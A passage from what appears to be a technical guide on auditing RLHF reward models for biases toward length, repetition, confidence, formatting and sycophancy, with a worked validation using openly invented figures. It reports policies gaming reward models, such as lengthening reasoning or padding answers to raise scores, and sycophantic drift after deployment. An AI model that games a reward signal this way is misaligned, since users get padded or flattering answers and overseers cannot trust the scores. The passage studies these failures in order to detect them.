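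Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked a different question: which features help a reward model on pairs it has never seen, and which pairs it gets right only after training on them. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was in the training set 20 times and held out five times. Memorisation is the difference between the two averages:

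memorisation = P(right choice | pair in training) − P(right choice | pair held out)

If a reward model picks the preferred answer in a pair with probability 0.9 after training on that pair and 0.4 without training on it, the pair scores 0.5. The researchers scored pairs this way in two datasets of human choices and related the scores to 84 features of the answers.

The reward models relied on length and on compliance with the request as general rules. They did well on unseen pairs in which people had preferred the longer or more compliant answer, but had to memorise the exceptions. Sycophancy mattered little overall, except when an answer adopted the user's framing without question. When only the preferred answer did this, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs, so they seem to have rewarded it less than the annotators did. Like the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues, this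 suggests that a trained policy can become sycophantic even if its reward model favours flattery no more than people do, because the annotators may favour it too.

In one of the datasets, the strongest influence was which language model had written the answer. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of the language models that people tended to prefer. Fein and colleagues found traces of the same effect when they correlated rewards with how typical an answer was of a particular language model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A tester can remove most of this confound by drawing all the audit's answers from one policy or by adding a constant for each language model to the regression.

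### Measuring repetition

Repetition is the simplest way to make an answer longer without making it better. It has several measures, and they can disagree. The most common is the share of repeated n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words:

repetition = 1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

A repetition score can be interpreted only if the tester reports how it was calculated. Without punctuation, the text "Save your work. Then restart. Save your work." has eight words and seven two-word runs. Two of those runs repeat earlier ones, so the repetition score is 2/7, or 0.29. For three-word runs it is 1/6, or 0.17. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) uses the larger of the two scores, after removing code and formulas. *HAPO* (2025) instead counts the share of words that belong to any repeated three-word run, which here is six out of eight, or 0.75.

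| Measure | How to calculate it | What it catches | What it misses or misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated n-grams | 1 minus the share of different n-grams | Phrases copied word for word | Paraphrases; common phrases such as "of the" push it up in any long text |
| Compression ratio | Size of the text divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip | Long copied passages and reused templates | Paraphrases; very short texts hardly compress at all |
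| Near-duplicate sentences | Share of sentences whose similarity to an earlier sentence exceeds a threshold | Points restated in other words | Steps that are worded alike but differ in one important number |

The first two measures rise with length even in good writing. To compare answers of different lengths, the tester can calculate both measures over passages of fixed length, such as 200 words, and average the results. Repetition will still correlate with length in most samples, so a controlled test is more informative than adding repetition to the regression.

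That test lengthens one answer by the same number of tokens in three ways: copying sentences it already contains, padding it with general remarks, and adding relevant information. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens scores 1.0, and 50 more tokens raise the score to 1.2 with copied sentences, 1.3 with padding and 1.7 with relevant information. The reward model is then giving 0.2 for words that add nothing, another 0.1 for new wording and a further 0.4 for information. A sound reward model would score the copied version below 1.0. The tester should place copies in the middle of the answer as well as at the end, in case the reward model reacts only to an odd ending, and check that more copies lower the score further.

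Wu and colleagues make the same edit to both answers in a pair and check that the ranking holds. They edit both because a change such as adding quotation marks may justify a lower score for either answer. This tests stability well, but a reward model that gave a bonus for every repeated sentence could pass, since both answers would get the bonus. To detect the bonus, each edited answer needs to be scored against its original.

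Published evidence on how reward models score repeated text is thin, especially from controlled tests of current models. The closest experiment tested older evaluation metrics. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) damaged good texts in various ways and counted a metric as failing if the damaged texts did not score lower. Adding copies of the last four words raised the scores from several metrics that use the probability a language model assigns to the text. One of these metrics gave ordinary encyclopedia paragraphs −25.6 and random strings of the ten most frequent four-word phrases −4.5, where higher is better. Reward models are usually built from language models, so they could have the same weakness, but training on human choices may remove it.

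More recent evidence is indirect. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows one example where a reward model that scores each token gave high scores inside a sentence's second repetition, while one that scores longer segments did not. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small Qwen model's repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 after training on a rubric-based reward, but fell to 7.5 after training with the paper's own method. The rise could mean that the judge overlooks repetition, but training can also make a policy repetitive for other reasons.

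Some repetition is useful, especially in mathematics, where a solution may restate an equation before changing it. When *HAPO* subtracted the share of repeated text from the reward for mathematical reasoning, answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three benchmarks. The researchers suspect the penalty was too strong. A tester should therefore judge repetition separately for explanations and worked solutions.

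### Confidence and formatting

A reward model may also prefer answers that sound confident. Fein and colleagues tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of right and wrong answers. A reward model should score direct right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge also makes the answer seven words longer, so a reward model that penalizes length could fail the test for that reason. Adding a neutral opening of the same length would be an easy control.

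In a second test, they attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. A reward model that used the labels sensibly would favour high confidence on the questions it could answer and low confidence on the others. The rank correlation between the preferred label and whether the reward model answered correctly was 0.35 for the best of the five models and zero for DeBERTa.

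Simple counts are enough to start measuring formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the asterisks that mark bold text. These counts can go into the joint regression along with length. Deletion tests, like those in the forecasting study, show whether formatting itself raises the score. Researchers need to compare the results with human choices between the formatted and unformatted versions, since readers often prefer a list.

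## Deciding whether a reward model passes: a worked validation

Suppose a company wants to improve a general chat assistant by sampling 16 answers to each prompt and showing the user the one a reward model scores highest. The company counts one answer as better than another if annotators choose it when they have time to read both closely and look things up. It has two candidate reward models, and all the figures for them in this section are invented.

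| Result | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy where the better answer is shorter | 58% | 70% |
| Within-prompt length correlation | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Change in answer length under best-of-16 | +40% | +6% |
| Gain in human win rate under best-of-16 | 2 points | 5 points |

The company would choose A on overall accuracy, but most of A's lead could come from the mix of pairs in the test set. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 60% of the test pairs. A must then be right on 88% of those pairs, since 0.4 × 58 + 0.6 × 88 = 76, and B on 75%. If both kinds of pair counted equally, A would score 73% and B 72.5%. B would lead if the shorter answer were better in more than 52% of pairs.

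The best-of-16 results matter most because best-of-16 selection is the intended use. Annotators compared each selected answer with an ordinary answer from the reference policy, so random selection would win 50% of the time. A's choices won 52% and B's won 55%, which makes B the better choice for this use. If the annotators partly mistook length for quality, A benefited more because its choices were much longer, and its real gain over random selection is probably below 2 points.

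The correlation alone would have understated A's effect on length. If the lengths of answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 45% of their average, the covariance forecast for best-of-16 is a length increase of 0.35 × 1.77 × 45%, or 28%, for A and 6% for B. The answers chosen using A were 40% longer. A few very long answers may explain the difference, because the normal approximation doesn't allow for them.

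A different result on the criterion could reverse the decision, but a higher benchmark score for A would not. If the company later used the assistant mainly for tutorials, and a new best-of-16 test on tutorial prompts gave A a gain of 6 points and B a gain of 3, A would be better for that use. The decision would also change if B scored responses that agree with mistaken users above correct answers far more often than A did. The company might then reject both models.

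### Cheap checks first

A sensible order for the checks is:

1. Score the labelled answer pairs, and compare the accuracy with that of a length-only baseline.
2. Score 16 answers from the reference policy to each of a few hundred prompts, and calculate the within-prompt correlations and covariance forecasts.
3. Score edited answers with added padding, flattery or repetition, and fixed answers under different user views.
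4. Run best-of-16 and collect human comparisons.
5. If the developer plans to train on the scores, train a policy briefly with each remaining candidate.

The first three steps mostly require scoring text, and the same labelled pairs work for every candidate. The last two require new human judgements or a training run for each candidate. In the forecasting study, the training runs took about 30 times as much computing time as everything else. The first three steps can therefore rule out bad candidates before they take up much human effort or computing time, but passing those steps isn't enough to approve a candidate.

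The early pass marks should be lenient, because a candidate that fails them never gets the more informative tests. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment, well-matched reward models with benchmark scores between about 50 and 69 trained policies of similar quality. A strict cut-off within that range would have removed reward models that worked about as well as the ones it kept. In the invented case, keeping only the most accurate candidate would have eliminated B.

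### Fixing the pass marks in advance

The company should write down its pass marks before scoring anything, because otherwise it could choose marks that favour the candidate it already likes. It should tie each mark to a baseline or to a cost it can justify. In the table, "reject" removes a candidate and "flag" requires a closer look. The brackets show 95% intervals, based on 1,740 labelled pairs and 4,000 human comparisons per candidate.

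| Check | Mark | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | Reject unless the whole interval is above the length-only baseline, 60% | 76% (74 to 78) | 73% (71 to 75) |
| Accuracy where the better answer is shorter | Reject below 50%, flag below 65% | 58% (54 to 62), flag | 70% (67 to 73) |
| Within-prompt length correlation | Flag above 0.2 | 0.35, flag | 0.08 |
| Length under best-of-16 | Flag an increase above 15% | +40%, flag | +6% |
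| Gain in human win rate | Reject below 3 points, or if the interval includes zero | 2 (0.5 to 3.5), reject | 5 (3.5 to 6.5) |

The 3-point threshold is the smallest gain that the company thinks would justify generating 16 answers instead of one. A company with cheaper computing might accept a 1-point gain, but it would then need more comparisons to reject A.

The length correlation has a flag rather than a pass/fail cut-off because no cut-off would suit every use. A correlation of 0.35 lengthens answers half as much if the policy's answers to each prompt vary half as much in length. The relationship between quality and length also depends on the type of request, so a good reward model might have a clearly positive correlation on how-to questions and a negative one on requests for summaries.

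Even zero measured dependence on length is not a safe target, because training on such scores can still change the length of answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a policy using the scores of a frozen critic, the kind of network that predicts reward in PPO, as the reward, and varied how much of the scores' dependence on length was removed. With no correction, training made answers 35.2% shorter. Of two partial corrections, one made answers 4.2% shorter and the other made them 12.8% longer. The full correction looked best by the usual measure of dependence, but it made answers 33.6% longer, almost as large a change as with no correction.

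### How many pairs separate 76% from 73%

The number of answer pairs needed to detect a gap between two accuracies is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If each candidate scores its own random sample of pairs, the variance is 0.76 × 0.24 + 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.38. To detect a gap of 0.03, each candidate needs about 3,300 pairs, or 6,600 in total.

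It is much cheaper to have both candidates score the same pairs. The pairs that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and the variance becomes

variance = d − gap²

where d is the share of pairs on which exactly one candidate is right. If d is 0.20, about 1,740 pairs are enough, roughly a quarter of the labels. Even if the candidates' errors were unrelated, d would be 0.38 and they would need 3,300 shared pairs, half the total for separate samples. For A and B, d can't be below 0.126, because their accuracies differ by 12 points on 40% of the pairs and by 13 points on the rest.

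The matching test, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs on which the candidates differ. Suppose A alone is right on 200 of the 1,740 pairs and B alone on 148. The test statistic is (200 − 148) / √(200 + 148), or 2.8, which exceeds 1.96. A is therefore more accurate on pairs like these. The company should still choose B, because the sample size doesn't affect whether accuracy on these pairs predicts best-of-16 results.

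The company can reduce the number of human comparisons in the same way. To distinguish win rates of 52% and 55% against the reference policy, it needs about 4,300 comparisons for each candidate. If it shows annotators A's choice next to B's, the Bradley-Terry model implies that B's will win about 53% of the time, and 2,200 comparisons are enough to distinguish that from 50%. The company still needs some comparisons with the reference policy to check that either candidate improves on it.

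These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the test set has several pairs per prompt, the intervals will be too narrow unless the tester calculates them by resampling whole prompts. The number of reward models limits the precision of a correlation across them, however many pairs each model scores.

### What a validation report should state

A reader should be able to tell from the report which use the evidence covers. For candidate B, the entries might look like this:

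| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Choices by annotators with web access and ten minutes per pair, who repeated their choice 74% of the time |
| Prompts | Random sample of last month's chats, with the share of each kind of request |
| Reference policy | Name and version of the assistant, its sampling settings, and the base models of the policy and the reward model |
| Optimisation method and strength | Best-of-16, no training, KL divergence of about 1.8 |
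| Features tracked | Changes in length, lists, repetition, stated confidence and agreement with mistaken users |
| Results with intervals | Accuracy 73% (71 to 75), gain in win rate 5 points (3.5 to 6.5) |
| Pass marks | Each mark, the date the company set it, and the results of rejected candidates |

The list of features matters most when a developer has corrected a bias. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama policy with GRPO and a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average length was 170 tokens, compared with 204 without a penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions was unchanged. But the policy's stated confidence was higher (0.84 compared with 0.80), and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions was lower (41% compared with 56%). A developer who measured only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction had succeeded.

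They recommend that developers who correct a bias track at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the optimised policy, report how the correction changed the scale of the scores, and repeat the test with reference policies from two different model families. They reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none gave enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting the problem to another feature. Twelve showed that the optimised policy had improved, but didn't report enough about what else had changed.

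For a policy that reasons before it answers, the report should give the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes RLHF runs in which responses rapidly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning, although the reward model saw only the final answers. The developers attribute the growth to the policy using more reasoning to earn a better score. A test of the reward model's length bias could not have detected this growth.

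### When to validate again

The company can keep using B as long as it does so in the way the report describes. A new policy is the clearest reason to repeat the validation. Lamparth and colleagues prove, for an idealised case in which a developer corrects a bias in a reward model, that four reference policies can give four different outcomes, from a clean improvement to a loss of quality, even when the reward model, the correction and the audit results are the same. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but the drop that Malik and colleagues found with mismatched base models suggests that the risk is real.

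New prompts are another reason. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse. The developers therefore trained the policy only on prompts from that data. They also left out mathematics prompts, because including them in early experiments had lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2%.

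How much of the validation to repeat after increasing optimisation depends on the size of the increase. In the normal approximation, moving from best-of-16 to best-of-64 raises the expected top score from 1.77 to 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The forecast for B's lengthening rises from 6% to about 8%, so a small new sample of human comparisons should be enough. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, so it needs a pilot run. When *Unlocking the Critic* trained a policy on the critic's uncorrected scores, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and validation results fell by 17 points, so the company would need to check the policy well before the end of the run.

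The company should also repeat the validation if it adds a length penalty, rescales the scores or combines them with another reward. For smaller changes, it can first score the new policy's answers to a few hundred prompts. If the covariances with length and the other features have barely changed, it can go straight to a reduced best-of-16 test.

### What developers have published about their own checks

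Developers of open reward models rely heavily on offline benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested eight new reward models on seven such benchmarks. They warn against relying on any single one because, among 31 earlier open reward models, an increase on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 did not consistently come with better results on other benchmarks. They also report RM-Bench accuracy by style, which is more useful for detecting length bias than an average. Their main 8-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% on Easy, 95.0% on Normal and 86.5% on Hard. These scores imply that style counted about a quarter as much as correctness, whereas the two counted about equally in the first Skywork model of that size.

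The same reward model agreed with 77.3% of the users' votes in PPE, nearly ten points above the best model from any other developer in the comparison. A model of similar size, trained on the same data but from a different base model, reached 70.6%. Because single votes are noisy, anyone adopting the model should check whether its training data overlap with the votes or share their biases. The paper puts RLHF and human evaluation in an appendix, but they are the more relevant evidence for a developer who plans to train on the model's scores.

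*Nemotron-Cascade* comes closest to the worked decision. Its developers trained reward models of four sizes, with RewardBench scores from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest, and then trained the same policy with each. They judged the policies on ArenaHard, an automatic evaluation that uses difficult user prompts, with and without an adjustment for style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model did much worse after the adjustment, and its reward had risen largely because its answers got longer. Answer length was far more stable with the largest reward model. Unlike in the invented case, the more accurate reward model was also the less biased one, but the developers learned about the length problem from the training runs.

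When the developers limited extreme rewards from the smallest reward model, the policy's best ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, but its style-adjusted score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. Even policies trained with the largest reward model lost 12 to 21 points on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions such as word limits, although they gained 18 to 20 points on ArenaHard. The developers attribute the loss partly to a conflict between those instructions and the qualities that the reward model scores highly, and they added a separate training stage to reverse the loss.

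*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes validation that continues during training. For questions with known answers, its developers compared best-of-N results with pass@N, the share of questions on which at least one of the N answers is correct. If pass@16 is 80% and best-of-16 gets 68% right, the reward model missed an available correct answer on 12% of questions. They also varied the lengths in the reward model's training data and added adversarial examples, but found that these offline measures often failed to prevent length bias during reinforcement learning. They now monitor length throughout training and recalibrate the reward model if answers grow without improving. The report describes this monitoring only in general terms and gives no thresholds that other developers could copy.

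As answers grew longer, *Nemotron 3 Nano* penalized length relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so hard questions could still get long answers. It also gave a bonus to the shortest answer or reasoning in a group, but only if the answer's quality score was near the top. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a known risk has no pass mark. Its staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for deployment measured it. Each component of the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, which is a strong reason to validate the final combination of rewards. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems in areas such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measurement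 or testers' impressions.
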